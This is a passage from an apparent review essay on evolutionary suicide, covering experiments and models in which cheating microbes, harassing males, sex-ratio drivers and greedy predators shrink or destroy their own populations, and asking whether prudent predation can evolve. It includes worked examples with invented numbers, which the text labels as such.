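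Paul and Katrina Rainey studied floating mats of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In unshaken broth, the liquid below the surface soon runs short of oxygen. Some mutants overproduce a sticky polymer that holds daughter cells together, and these cells form a mat at the surface, where there is still oxygen. Making the polymer slowed their growth to about 80% of their non-sticky ancestor's rate while food was plentiful.

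The Raineys started cultures with sticky cells alone. Within five days, mutants that no longer stuck together had appeared, without anyone adding them. Such a cell can ride in the mat and get oxygen without paying for the glue, but it does nothing to hold the mat up. When the Raineys grew the two types together, cheaters made up 24% of the cells in the mat by the third day. A mat like this gave way under 79 mg of glass beads, while a mat of sticky cells alone could hold 432 mg. The mats with cheaters collapsed abruptly after the fourth day. (Pure mats also sank in the end, but gradually, because they grew too heavy.)

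These cheaters destroyed the mat but not the population. The bacteria could survive for a time in the broth without a mat, so after each collapse new sticky mutants arose and formed another.

When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a mound called a fruiting body. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a small minority turn into spores, and the rest either die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. Cheaters form few spores on their own, but they form more than their share in groups that include non-cheaters.

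Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed *Myxococcus* cheaters with the normal strain and took them through several cycles of starvation and regrowth. In each cycle, the cells built fruiting bodies, and the spores then germinated. Some cheaters persisted, others caused their own extinction, and in some cases the whole population died out. *Myxococcus* is therefore a stronger example of lethal cheating than the floating mats, though the outcome depends on which cheater is involved.

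A calculation with invented numbers shows how cycles of famine can turn a steady advantage into a sudden collapse. Let p be the share of normal cells when a famine begins. Suppose that each normal cell leaves 0.04p spores on average, that each cheater leaves twice as many, and that each spore can grow into at most 100 cells before the next famine. From one famine to the next, the population can then multiply by at most

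4p(2 − p),

and the share of normal cells changes from p to p/(2 − p).

| Famine | Normal cells at the start | Greatest possible change in numbers by the next famine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | × 4.0 |
| 3 | 69% | × 3.6 |
| 5 | 36% | × 2.4 |
| 6 | 22% | × 1.6 |
| 7 | 12% | × 0.93 |
| 8 | 7% | × 0.51 |
| 9 | 3% | × 0.27 |

For six cycles the population can replace itself, and if food limits its size, an observer who counted cells only after regrowth might notice nothing wrong. After that, it shrinks faster with every famine. The cheaters still leave twice as many spores per cell as the normal strain, but far too few to replace themselves. Famine removes cells from this population, as the pump did in the chemostat.

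Real *Myxococcus* populations can also evolve a defence against cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which continuous exploitation led to the evolution of a cooperating strain that could suppress the cheaters, probably by releasing an inhibitory substance.

### Yeast that live with their cheaters

Baker's yeast growing on sucrose is the standard example of a microbial public good, but non-producers usually don't destroy the population. The enzyme invertase breaks down sucrose just outside the cell's membrane, so the producer captures only about 1% of the glucose and fructose released, and the rest diffuses away to other cells. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* summarises an earlier experiment by Jeff Gore and colleagues in which producers and non-producers usually ended up coexisting.

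Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, tested how this coexistence affects population size. They grew producers and cheaters, a strain without the invertase gene, in small shaken wells, and each day transferred 1/667 of each culture to fresh medium. Producers alone settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre if they started with enough cells. Mixed cultures settled at about 57,800, a drop too small to distinguish from measurement error, even though only 8.6% of their cells were producers.

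Producers survive because they grow faster than cheaters when glucose is scarce. When producers are plentiful, so is glucose, and cheaters grow faster because they don't use resources to make invertase. As cheaters take over, glucose falls and the culture becomes sparser. The 1% of its glucose that a producer keeps then matters a great deal, because there is little else to live on, and producers grow faster than cheaters until glucose is plentiful again. Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures for five days and another 60 for eight. When they plotted density against the producers' share, the surviving cultures spiralled towards the mixed equilibrium.

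Cultures that started too sparse went extinct. As these cultures declined, selection raised the share of producers, the cells the population needed, but too slowly to save it.

The cheaters' effect showed up when Sanchez and Gore made conditions harsher by diluting the cultures more. They compared six cultures of producers with six mixed cultures in each treatment:

| Treatment | Producers alone that survived | Mixed cultures that survived |
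| --- | --- | --- |
| Dilution by 32,000 for a single day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sudden lasting change from 667 to 1,739 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The same change in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The number of producers explains most of this. A mixed culture has about 5,000 producers per microlitre, a twelfth as many as a pure one. After a normal daily transfer, about 7 per microlitre remain in the mixed culture and 89 in the pure one. After a much larger dilution, too few producers remain to make the glucose the culture needs to regrow. If conditions worsen slowly instead, the producers' share of the population has time to rise.

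These deaths are not evolutionary suicide, because the mixed populations, though selection had made them more vulnerable, were viable until the experimenters disturbed them. Counting cells would not have revealed this vulnerability, since a culture about to fail looked almost exactly like a safe one.

Cheaters may even benefit a yeast population. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* examines how a mixed population can yield more cells than producers alone. One reason is that yeast keep making invertase after the sucrose has run out, so a population of pure producers wastes resources. If the yeast in the model make invertase only in response to sucrose, a population without cheaters has the highest yield.

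*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (2025) goes further and questions whether making invertase should be called cooperation. It argues that the label led researchers to expect a tragedy of the commons in well-mixed yeast, when an ecologist comparing the strains' growth on sucrose would have seen that producers do better when rare. I find this persuasive for yeast, but less so for the chemostat, where the producers bore a cost mainly for others' benefit and the population collapsed.

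### Bacteria that need no cheaters to die

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* on glucose. As the cells multiplied, they released acids that lowered the pH of the medium from neutral to about 4, which they cannot survive. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells.

They confirmed that acid was the cause by adding a phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. A small amount of buffer slowed the deaths, and a larger amount prevented them. The population also survived when its growth was slowed by less glucose or by moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, substances that would normally harm the bacteria. Larger doses killed the cells directly.

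At intermediate levels of buffer, dense cultures died and sparse ones survived. This is the reverse of an Allee effect. A decline can improve conditions for the remaining cells, because fewer cells make less acid. When the researchers moved 1% of the culture to fresh medium each day, its density swung up and down. In the chemostat, however, fewer cells made less enzyme, which caused the population to decline further.

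Such self-poisoning seems to occur in more than one species. Ratzke and colleagues took 119 soil isolates and selected those that changed the pH most. Of the 21 strains they report on, 5 died at low buffer but grew at high buffer, and another 4 grew more slowly at low buffer. These proportions are presumably lower among soil bacteria in general, because the strains were not chosen at random. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that *Pseudomonas veronii* makes its medium too alkaline, rather than too acidic, and dies out unless buffer slows the change.

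Ratzke and colleagues speculate that ecological suicide could be the end result of evolutionary suicide. A cell that burns glucose quickly might outgrow one that burns it slowly and does less damage to the medium, even if the fast type eventually kills the whole population. The *Paenibacillus* experiment does not test this, because it includes no slower strain for comparison. A suggestive case is *Burkholderia*, whose normal strains use quorum sensing to switch their metabolism before the medium becomes deadly, while mutants without quorum sensing die. This shows that a heritable change can remove the protection, but not that the mutants would spread in a population of normal cells, which evolutionary suicide requires.

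### When cheating is fatal

The bacteria in the chemostat and the yeast in the wells were both well mixed, depended on an enzyme to use their main food, and lost cells continually. The yeast lost more, because each daily transfer carried over only 1/667 of the culture, while the chemostat's outflow would dilute a non-growing culture about 18-fold in a day. Cheaters made up half or more of some yeast cultures from the start, so a high starting share of cheaters is not enough to explain a collapse either.

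The most obvious difference is the private share. Lerch, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *How public can public goods be?*, place goods on a scale from public to private. An enzyme released into a dense, shaken culture is at the public end, and the products of a reaction in the cell wall are about halfway along. In their simplest model, a producer keeps a fraction α of what it makes and pays a cost γ per unit made. If it produces at rate f and takes up the shared resource at rate U, then

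producer's growth = (α − γ)f + U

non-producer's growth = U.

In a well-mixed population, producers outcompete cheaters if α is greater than γ and lose to them if it is smaller. Coexistence requires another condition, and in yeast it seems to be that a little captured sugar helps a starving cell far more than a well-fed one. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* treats the metabolic burden of invertase and the fraction of sugar captured as adjustable quantities. Depending on their values, cheaters take over and the population collapses, the two types coexist, or producers dominate.

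Quorum sensing may be a second reason why the bacteria did worse. Sparse yeast producers can still feed themselves slowly, but sparse *P. aeruginosa* cells stop making protease, so a private share would not help them. In *Cheater suppression and stochastic clearance through quorum sensing*, Moffett, Thomas and colleagues (2022) found a similar trade-off in a model of small populations. Quorum sensing made cheaters less likely to take over. But when the good took few resources to make and there was no other food, it also shortened the average time to extinction, which they call a weak form of evolutionary suicide.

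Mixing matters because it gives cheaters access to every producer's output. If the cells live in separate patches, a crash can leave only producers in some patches, and those populations can regrow. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria whose public good protects them from a lethal stress. They found that a collapse caused by cheaters can help rescue cooperation when space limits how widely the cells interact.

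So cheating seems most likely to destroy a population when the good is essential, the cells are well mixed, losses continue, and producers keep little or nothing for themselves. None of these experiments varied all four conditions in one organism, so it's hard to say how much each contributes. The bacteria and the yeast also differ in other ways, including how much making their enzymes slows their growth.

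Whether microbes need the shared good to survive may matter most outside the laboratory. Experimenters choose media in which the microbes have almost nothing else to live on, but an infection offers more alternatives. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, West and Griffin report, *P. aeruginosa* gradually loses the ability to make siderophores, the secreted molecules that scavenge iron. Cheaters that still absorb siderophores outcompete the cells that make them, and once no cells make any, the bacteria also lose the ability to absorb them. The infection persists because the cells switch to a less efficient system that takes iron from haem, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin, without sharing it with neighbouring cells.

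## Does evolutionary suicide happen outside the laboratory?

Biologists have not yet documented evolutionary suicide in a wild population. They have seen wild and fenced populations shrink because of male behavior, and they have found that fossil species whose males devoted more resources to reproduction tended to die out sooner, but none of these cases is complete proof. The clearest demonstration comes from caged fruit flies that carried a rearranged chromosome. Evolutionary suicide may be rare in nature, or it may be fairly common but hard to detect.

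### What proof would require

An extinction counts as evolutionary suicide only if the harmful trait was heritable, individuals with it left more descendants than neighbours without it, and the population would have survived if the trait had not spread. López-Sepulcre and Rankin (2005) explain in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* that nobody had tested the idea properly by then because a researcher would have to follow an adaptation while it spread and then work out exactly why the population died. Researchers also cannot rerun events in the wild with only the ancestral type, as they can in experiments with microbes.

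| Case | Kind of evidence | Heritable trait? | Favoured within the population? | Extinction caused by its spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caged fruit flies whose males have only sons | Experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common lizards with too many males | Experiment and model | Not tested | Plausible, not measured | Steep decline; extinction in the model |
| Tortoises on Golem Grad island | Field study and projection | Not tested | Not measured | Decline; extinction projected |
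| Fossil ostracods with high male investment | Correlation across species | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
| Fish with a "Trojan gene" | Model | Yes, by design | Assumed; absent in carp | In the model only |

### Too many males

Male common lizards bite females when they mate. In *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005) tested how an excess of males affects a population. They stocked 12 netted enclosures in a French meadow, each 10 metres square, with about 73 lizards apiece, 18 of them adults. Six enclosures got 14 adult males and 4 adult females, and the other six got 4 adult males and 14 adult females. Lizards could leave along a 20-metre corridor, and the researchers moved those that did to another enclosure with the same sex ratio.

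After a year, the male-biased populations had fallen from an average of 73.2 lizards to 35.3, while the female-biased ones had grown from 73.3 to 118.3. Part of that gap would have arisen even without male aggression, because the male-biased enclosures started with only 10 females, counting yearlings and adults, compared with 20 in the female-biased ones, and so would have produced fewer young.

Data on individual females are better evidence. Among yearling and adult females, the odds of surviving the year were about twelve times lower where males outnumbered females. That would reduce an 80% chance of survival to roughly 25%. Females there also produced about two fewer hatchlings each, in a species that lays five eggs on average. They had more than twice as many mating scars and nearly three times as much wounded skin on their backs. Competition for food is a poor explanation, because females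 grew equally well in both treatments and the extra deaths came in spring, when the lizards mate.

Biologists had generally expected a surplus of one sex to correct itself because the more common sex would die or leave more often. The male lizards did neither, and females died instead, so the share of males in the male-biased populations rose from 56.5% to 81% within the year.

The enclosed populations did not go extinct during the experiment, so Le Galliard and colleagues used a model to estimate their extinction risk. The risk grew about ten times as fast as in a model that ignored sex, and about five times as fast as in one with two sexes but no aggression. In the model, survival and breeding recover somewhat once the lizards become sparse and food is plentiful, but by then the population is so small that chance events soon drive it extinct. They also cite 16 other experimental populations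 in which the share of males rose from 40% to 61% over four years while numbers fell and many populations died out. This fits the model, though it doesn't isolate aggression as the cause.

The experiment leaves out the first step of evolutionary suicide, the spread of a harmful trait, because the researchers set the sex ratio themselves. They argue, reasonably, that coercing females probably evolved because it benefits males in the short term, but they did not compare the offspring of more and less aggressive males. Rankin and colleagues class the lizards as a component tragedy. They also give theoretical reasons why harassment might stop short of extinction: it may benefit males less in a sparse population, and females may evolve defences. The lizards had not evolved the obvious defence of leaving, since females moved out more often when females were in excess than when males were.

 

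An experiment with the mite *Sancassania berlesei* comes closer to isolating the trait. Some males are "fighters" and others are unarmed "scramblers". In *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, populations with fighters were about 52% smaller than those with scramblers. Numbers dropped suddenly when the researchers replaced scramblers with fighters, and rose when they did the reverse. The fighter populations also had a larger share of males, probably because fighters shortened females' lives. The type of male caused the decline, but the researchers replaced the scramblers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show fighters taking over by selection.

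### Tortoises on an island

The nearest wild counterpart is a population of Hermann's tortoises on Golem Grad, a protected island in North Macedonia. Males outnumber females 19 to 1 in parts of the island, according to Green Matters' *Female Tortoises in Macedonia Are Walking Off Cliffs* (2026). The males ram, bite and mount the females, sometimes wounding them badly, and some females fall from the cliffs while trying to escape.

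HuffPost's *Un estudio apunta que las tortugas hembra saltan de los acantilados* describes a study that drew on 16 years of monitoring and tested whether males drive female tortoises off cliffs on an island. Biologists put females in pens with an exit that led to a short, safe drop. Mainland females avoided the exit, but island females went over the edge when the biologists added several aroused males. Island females are also in worse condition than females in a nearby mainland population, lay fewer eggs and survive less well. If the trend continues, the last island female could die by 2083.

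QOSHE's *Self‑destructive behaviour among Hermann's tortoises on a Macedonian island* calls this the only known case of "demographic suicide" in the wild. "Demographic" is the right word, because nobody has shown that the tortoises evolved to be more aggressive. The surplus of males may have arisen by chance, or people may have brought more males than females to the island. Over a hundred males there have numbers engraved on their shells.

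A surplus of males can endanger a population without any change in behaviour. In *Sex Ratio Bias and Extinction Risk in an Isolated Population of Tuatara*, Grayson, Mitchell and colleagues (2014) found that the share of females was falling among tuatara, which are lizard-like reptiles, on a small New Zealand island. Their model predicts extinction. Nest temperature determines the sex of a tuatara, so a warming climate can produce a surplus of males without selection.

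### A chromosome that produces only sons

The fruit flies pass all three tests. Normally half of a male's sperm carry his Y chromosome and produce sons. Some genetic elements disable the sperm that lack them, an effect biologists call meiotic drive. In *Experimental Population Genetics of Meiotic Drive Systems I*, Lyttle (1977) used males whose Y chromosome was coupled to such an element, so they fathered only sons. When these males competed with normal flies in cages, their share rose until there were too few females to sustain the population. Extinction generally took about seven generations.

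It was so quick because, if both kinds of male father equally many offspring, a driving male has twice as many sons as a normal male, so the ratio of driving to normal males doubles every generation. If the ratio starts at 1 to 9, it reaches 64 to 9 after six generations, and only about 6% of the next offspring are female. Even if each mother can raise ten young, she then leaves an average of 0.6 daughters. The driving chromosome keeps its advantage however few flies remain, the same condition that led to extinction in the public-good example in the section on theory.

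Flies can evolve a defence if they have time. When females are scarce, parents that produce daughters have more grandchildren, so selection favours suppressors, which are genes elsewhere in the genome that block the driver. In *Experimental Population Genetics of Meiotic Drive Systems. III* (1981), Lyttle reports that caged populations normally accumulated suppressors, and that one population neutralised the driver through abnormal numbers of sex chromosomes.

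Natural drivers can also reduce fertility. In wild *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a driving X chromosome and father almost only daughters. Policansky (1974), in *Sex-ratio, meiotic drive, and group selection in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, found that these males make about half as many sperm as normal males and fertilise about half as many eggs. That would roughly cancel the gain from passing the X to nearly every offspring instead of half of them. Lyttle's cage experiments therefore show that drive can destroy a population, but they don't show how often this happens in nature.

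### The Trojan gene

In 1999 William Muir and Richard Howard predicted that a few genetically modified fish could drive a wild population extinct. They based their model on the medaka, a small Japanese fish, and assumed that an added growth gene makes males larger and better at winning mates but their young less likely to survive.

As a hypothetical example, suppose males with the gene get three times as many matings as other males, females with it do no better than other females, and carriers are only 70% as likely to survive to breeding age. Averaged over the sexes, carriers have twice the mating success of other fish, so while the gene is rare, its frequency relative to the normal version grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 each generation. Once every fish has the gene, it no longer makes a male larger than his rivals, but it still reduces survival. If a pair could previously produce at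 most 2.5 offspring that survived to breeding age, it can now produce at most 1.75, which is too few to replace the parents.

The prediction depends on large males winning more matings, which varies between species. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* reports paternity tests on 1,138 offspring from modified and wild carp. Males of every size had bred successfully, probably because carp spawn in groups. Without the mating advantage, a gene that lowers survival should disappear. The Trojan gene effect is therefore a plausible risk for some species, but it has not been documented in the wild.

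### Costly males in the fossil record

Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with hinged shells that fossilise well. In one large group, males have longer shells than females, apparently to make room for copulatory organs that can fill a third of the body. Fernandes Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism in Cyprideis* because, if correct, it would let palaeontologists estimate male investment in sexual traits from shells alone.

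Several of the same researchers then compared fossil species from the late Cretaceous and reported in 2018 that species with the highest male investment had gone extinct at about ten times the rate of those with the lowest. This evidence is unusual because it concerns actual extinctions, but it is a correlation, and species with high male investment may have differed in other ways that put them at risk. Even if male investment did raise the extinction rate, it may have done so by making species less able to cope with some outside change, which would not be evolutionary suicide in the strict sense.

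Comparisons among living species have similar limits, because their extinction risk has to be estimated. Rankin and colleagues cite studies that link this risk to intense competition between sperm in birds and to large genomes in plants, which tend to contain more selfish DNA.

### Why so few cases turn up

Evolutionary suicide could be common and still leave few living examples. If half of all new populations evolved a fatal trait and lasted 50 years, while the other half lasted 50,000, only about one in a thousand populations in a survey of living ones would be from the short-lived half.

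Some extinct species left fossils, but these seldom show what caused the extinction. A fossil shell may show how much males invested in reproduction, but not whether the males that invested most had more offspring than others in the last few hundred generations before extinction.

None of this is evidence that evolutionary suicide is common. Examples would also be scarce if competition within a species were rarely strong enough to drive it extinct. Because of survivorship bias, the shortage of examples is weak evidence either way.

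### What extinction leaves behind

If species prone to ruinous conflict die out sooner, the species that remain should be less prone to it. Biologists call this species-level selection, and many have thought it weak because species die out far less often than individuals die. Rankin and colleagues argue that competition between species makes it stronger, because a species that wastes enough through conflict can lose to a rival and die out, even if the conflict alone would not have destroyed it.

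In the model, two species share a range of resources. Members of one species can fight each other for a larger share, but fighting uses effort that could have gone into reproduction. With a modest incentive to fight, fighting evolves to a level of about 9%. This reduces the species' population only a little when it lives alone. With the peaceful competitor present, it goes extinct before its fighting reaches that level. With half the incentive, both species survive, but the fighting one is much rarer than it would otherwise have been.

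They then simulated many species that could split, evolve and die out. Each species had its own incentive for selfishness, and its individuals always evolved whatever level of selfishness that incentive rewarded. Where conflict was very wasteful, the median incentive fell from 3.46 to 1.65 among species that lived in isolation, and to 0.63 among those that competed with others. It fell because the species with the strongest incentives had died out, not because any species had become more restrained for the common good.

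A species' genetics can affect the incentive to cheat. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, some cells die to form a stalk that helps others disperse as spores. A cell might gain by avoiding the stalk, and losing the gene *dimA* lets it do so, but the loss also lowers its chances of becoming a spore. Rankin and colleagues suggest that species with such genetic links should last longer, so the links should become common. They concede that this is hard to distinguish from the simpler possibility that conflict seldom causes extinction.

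Plants provide some of the best evidence that species-level selection can oppose selection within populations. Many flowering plants reject their own pollen, but mutants that accept it can set seed without a partner. Lineages often lose the ability to reject their own pollen as a result. In 2010 Emma Goldberg and colleagues reported that, in the nightshade family, lineages that still reject their own pollen diversify faster than those that do not. This can keep self-rejection common in the family even though populations keep losing it. The result depends on a statistical reconstruction of the family's evolutionary tree, though. Because self-fertilisation is not a tragedy of the commons, the result also supports species-level selection in general rather than its effect on selfish conflict.

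Species-level selection works only by removing whole species or populations, so it cannot save a population that is already heading for extinction. Within a population of harassing males or driving chromosomes, the harmful trait keeps its advantage until the population dies out, whatever happened to earlier populations. Species-level selection can make such traits rarer among the surviving lineages, but only if some other lineages lack them. If a species has only one population, the species goes extinct when that population collapses.

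## Do predators evolve to spare their prey?

Predators can evolve to take less prey than they could, but mainly in models where those that overexploit their prey suffer much of the harm themselves. Where all the predators share one prey population, selection favours whichever type catches the most, even if this reduces the number of predators. Much of what looks like restraint in nature may have simpler causes, such as prey that are good at hiding. The best experimental evidence for real restraint comes from mites. A broader theory extends the idea to whole food webs, but the field evidence for it is indirect.

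### Slobodkin's proposal

In the 1960s the American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators evolve to be prudent, taking enough prey to sustain themselves but not so many that the prey run out. As Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022) explain in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, he had noticed that energy passed up food chains in the field with close to the highest efficiency an experimenter could achieve by harvesting grazing animals in the laboratory. Wild predators therefore seemed to be managing their prey about as well as the experimenter could.

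In 1973 John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that restraint in predators would require selection between groups, which they thought unlikely. Within a group, greedier predators would eat the prey that a restrained one left and have more offspring.

### Greedier predators, fewer predators

A standard model shows how far this can go. Let N be the number of prey, and let a be the attack rate, the fraction of the prey that one predator kills per unit of time. Without predators, the prey grow logistically at a rate of 1 up to a limit of 200. Each prey eaten adds 0.1 of a predator, and predators die at a rate of 0.2, so their numbers grow at the rate

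0.1aN − 0.2.

This is zero when N = 2/a, so a predator that attacks twice as fast needs half as many prey to hold steady.

| Attack rate | Prey | Predators | Prey eaten per unit of time | If prey die out below 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 100 | 25 | 50 | Both persist |
| 0.04 | 50 | 18.75 | 37.5 | Both persist |
| 0.08 | 25 | 10.9 | 21.9 | Both die out |

The 25 predators in the first row are the most that any attack rate can support, because the prey there are at half their limit, where they produce the most young. But a mutant with an attack rate of 0.04 grows at a rate of 0.2 among those residents. Once it has reduced the prey to 50, the original type declines at a rate of 0.1 and disappears. A mutant at 0.08 then displaces the 0.04 type in the same way, and each takeover leaves fewer predators.

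In this version neither species dies out, because numbers approach zero without reaching it, as in Matsuda and Abrams' forest.

Now suppose that the prey grow as before when they number more than 40, but an Allee effect makes them die out below 40. Predators with an attack rate of 0.04 still settle at 50 prey. The 0.08 mutant still invades, and it is still growing at a rate of 0.12 when the prey fall to 40. It drives the prey below 40, they die out, and the mutant starves. Any attack rate above 0.05 has this result. Just below 0.05, the population still contains about 16 predators, so it collapses from a moderate density, like the populations in the section on theory.

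The basic reproduction number summarises how aggressive a predator is. It is the number of offspring a predator would leave in its lifetime if no other predator were using the prey. Here it equals 100a, which gives 2, 4 and 8 for the three types. Predator and prey persist together only if this number lies between 1 and 5. In models where predators need time to handle their catch, the upper limit can instead come from widening cycles like those in the section on theory.

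Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg argue that chance alone is unlikely to keep the basic reproduction numbers of so many species within such a narrow range. They would expect these numbers to differ by a factor of much more than a hundred, given how widely hunting methods and defences vary.

### Prudence without restraint

A predator may leave prey alive simply because catching them would take more energy than they provide. If 50 of the prey in the model are always safe in burrows, the predator population holds steady when there are 50 + 2/a prey. Even an attack rate of 0.8, ten times the highest in the table, would leave 52.5 prey, still above the threshold of 40. Selection keeps favouring predators with higher attack rates, but they cannot reach the sheltered prey that keep the population going.

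The danger of hunting can also stop selection from raising the attack rate. Suppose that faster hunting is more dangerous, so that a predator's death rate is 0.1 + 250a² instead of 0.2. At an attack rate of 0.02, the death rate is still 0.2 and the prey settle at 100. But a mutant at 0.04 now gains 0.4 from its food and loses 0.5 to its higher death rate, so it dies out, as does a mutant at 0.01. The predators leave half the prey uneaten, as a prudent species would, but a predator that ate more would have fewer offspring over its lifetime.

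Something other than food may limit the predators. If the land has room for only five territories, predators with an attack rate of 0.08 will leave 120 prey. Predators that get in each other's way while hunting have a similar effect. Cannibalism can also protect a population. The theory section described a model in which a predator's diet evolves until the predator dies out, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* finds that this need not happen if adults also eat the young of their own species.

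Prey can survive across a region even if predators destroy them locally. Sabelis and Diekmann (1988) point out that when cycles in different places are out of step, predators do not wipe out their prey everywhere at once. Animals that escape from one patch can then recolonise another.

Prey might also survive by evolving better defences faster than predators evolve better attacks, but this seems unreliable as a general explanation. The "life–dinner principle" suggests that prey should evolve faster, because a prey animal that fails loses its life, while a predator that fails loses only a meal. However, *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* shows in two models that selection can easily be stronger on predators when prey greatly outnumber them, since each prey animal then seldom meets a predator. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg also cite food-web studies in which prey traits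 tend to evolve more slowly than those of their consumers.

Real restraint differs from all of these because a predator that took more prey would leave more offspring than its neighbours in the same place. Restraint can evolve only if restrained predators make up for that disadvantage elsewhere.

### Patches that burn out

In *Group Selection in Predator-Prey Communities* (1975), Michael Gilpin modelled predators and prey living in many separate patches. Predators that take more prey can outcompete more restrained ones within a patch, but they may then wipe out the prey there and die out themselves. Predators from patches where restraint was more common can then colonize the empty patch.

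This works only if greedy predators die out before they spread far. Suppose a greedy patch sends colonists to ten prudent patches before it collapses. If the colonists take over 8% of the patches they reach, each greedy patch produces 0.8 new ones on average, and greedy patches become rarer. If they take over 15%, each produces 1.5, and greedy patches spread until few prudent ones are left. More movement between patches therefore makes restraint harder to maintain.

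In later models by other researchers, attack rates can also evolve to levels at which both species persist. But Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, who defend the idea of evolved prudence, doubt that these models explain it in most predators. The models predict violent local booms and busts, which ecologists have reported in only a few closely linked pairs of species.

Restraint can evolve even without clearly separate groups. Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002), in *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*, simulated a grid in which each square is empty, holds prey, or holds prey under attack. Prey reproduce into neighbouring empty squares, and predators spread to neighbouring prey with a probability that can mutate. If predators and prey were well mixed, the fastest-spreading predators would win. On the grid, the probability instead settled at about 0.57 in one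 set of runs and 0.3 in another, where prey reproduced half as fast.

Faster-spreading strains kept appearing. On average, their numbers grew for about 30 generations and then began to decline, because they had destroyed the prey around them. Offspring stay close to their parents, so those that starved were mostly the strains' own descendants. Even so, these strains had more living descendants than the restrained type for roughly 200 generations, and an observer who followed them for only 100 would have concluded that selection favoured faster spread. The same reasoning applies to viruses that attack bacteria, which Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020) review in *Social Bacteriophages*.

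### Mites that leave early

A predator can also spare its prey by leaving. The predatory mite *Phytoseiulus persimilis* hunts spider mites on plants and often exterminates them, then has to drift away on the wind to find more. In *The milker-killer dilemma in spatially structured predator-prey interactions*, Van Baalen and Sabelis (1995) defined two extreme strategies. "Killers" stay until the prey are gone, while some "Milkers" leave at every stage of the interaction, so the remaining prey can keep breeding.

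In an example with invented numbers, a leaf carries 60 spider mites, which multiply at a rate of 0.2 a day. When one predator arrives, it and its descendants each eat 3 prey a day and multiply at a rate of 0.4 a day while food lasts. If none leave early, the prey last about 8 days and 25 predators then leave. If the predators are Milkers, and leave at a rate of 0.1 a day from the start, the prey last 11 days and about 36 predators leave in total. But a Killer that lands among these Milkers multiplies at 0.4 a day while their numbers on the leaf grow at only 0.3, and it eats the prey that the departing Milkers left for their relatives.

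Pels, de Roos and Sabelis (2002), in *Evolutionary dynamics of prey exploitation in a metapopulation of predators*, simulated many such patches, which migrants reached at random. They let one predator trait evolve at a time. When the trait was the rate of eating prey or of leaving a patch, predators and prey persisted, and the strategy that grew fastest within a patch did not win. Prudence was more likely to evolve through leaving early than through eating less. But when predators could evolve to produce more offspring from each prey, the whole system always went extinct. Prudence evolved only if something else limited how many offspring they could produce per prey.

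Real mites only partly fit the theory. In a 1999 experiment, Pels and Sabelis compared two lines from Sicily, each descended from a single female. The line from the coast, where populations were in contact, left only when its prey were nearly or completely gone. The line from a more isolated inland population left much earlier. However, Pels and Sabelis had picked these lines because they were the most extreme.

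In *Prey exploitation and dispersal strategies vary among natural populations*, Revynthi, Egas and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test with mites from 11 coastal sites in Turkey and Sicily. They put single females on infested rose leaves in small wind tunnels. The populations differed in how early they left, but none was an extreme Milker or Killer. Leaving early did not make the prey last longer or increase the number of predators the leaf produced. Leaves on which the prey lasted longer did produce more predators, but something other than early departure must have caused the difference.

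The same group then tried to breed the two strategies in *Artificial selection for timing of dispersal in predatory mites* (Revynthi, Verkleij and colleagues, 2022). They mixed mites from all 11 populations and selected for six rounds, each time breeding one line from the first mites to blow away and another from the last. Selection shifted the timing of departure in both directions, so it is at least partly heritable. When single females from each line founded colonies on fresh leaves, adult prey began to decline on day 8 with the early leavers and on day 5 with the late leavers. The early leavers' prey also lasted longer, and their colonies produced more dispersing predators in total.

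This is good evidence that restraint can be heritable and can benefit a colony, but Revynthi and colleagues had only one line of each kind. The lines may also have differed in some other way, such as how efficiently they turned prey into eggs. Each colony had a single founder and no outsiders, the conditions that favour Milkers most. The experiment did not test whether Milkers could survive an invasion by Killers.

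Leaving early does not always spare the prey. In *Social Familiarity Governs Prey Patch-Exploitation*, mites of the same species familiar with each other left sooner than unfamiliar ones but used up the prey faster.

### Prudence in a food web

Most predators eat several kinds of prey, so they do not necessarily starve after wiping one out. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg argue that this gives restraint another way to evolve.

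Adding a second prey species to the earlier calculation shows how. Both prey grow as before, but without the threshold at 40. A greedy predator attacks its favourite prey at a rate of 0.08 and the other at 0.02. The second prey alone can feed 25 predators, which together kill the favourite twice as fast as it can reproduce, so the favourite dies out. Ecologists call this apparent competition, because one prey species harms another by feeding their shared predator. If the predator attacks at half these rates, 0.04 and 0.01, both prey survive, though only about 12 of the favourite remain.

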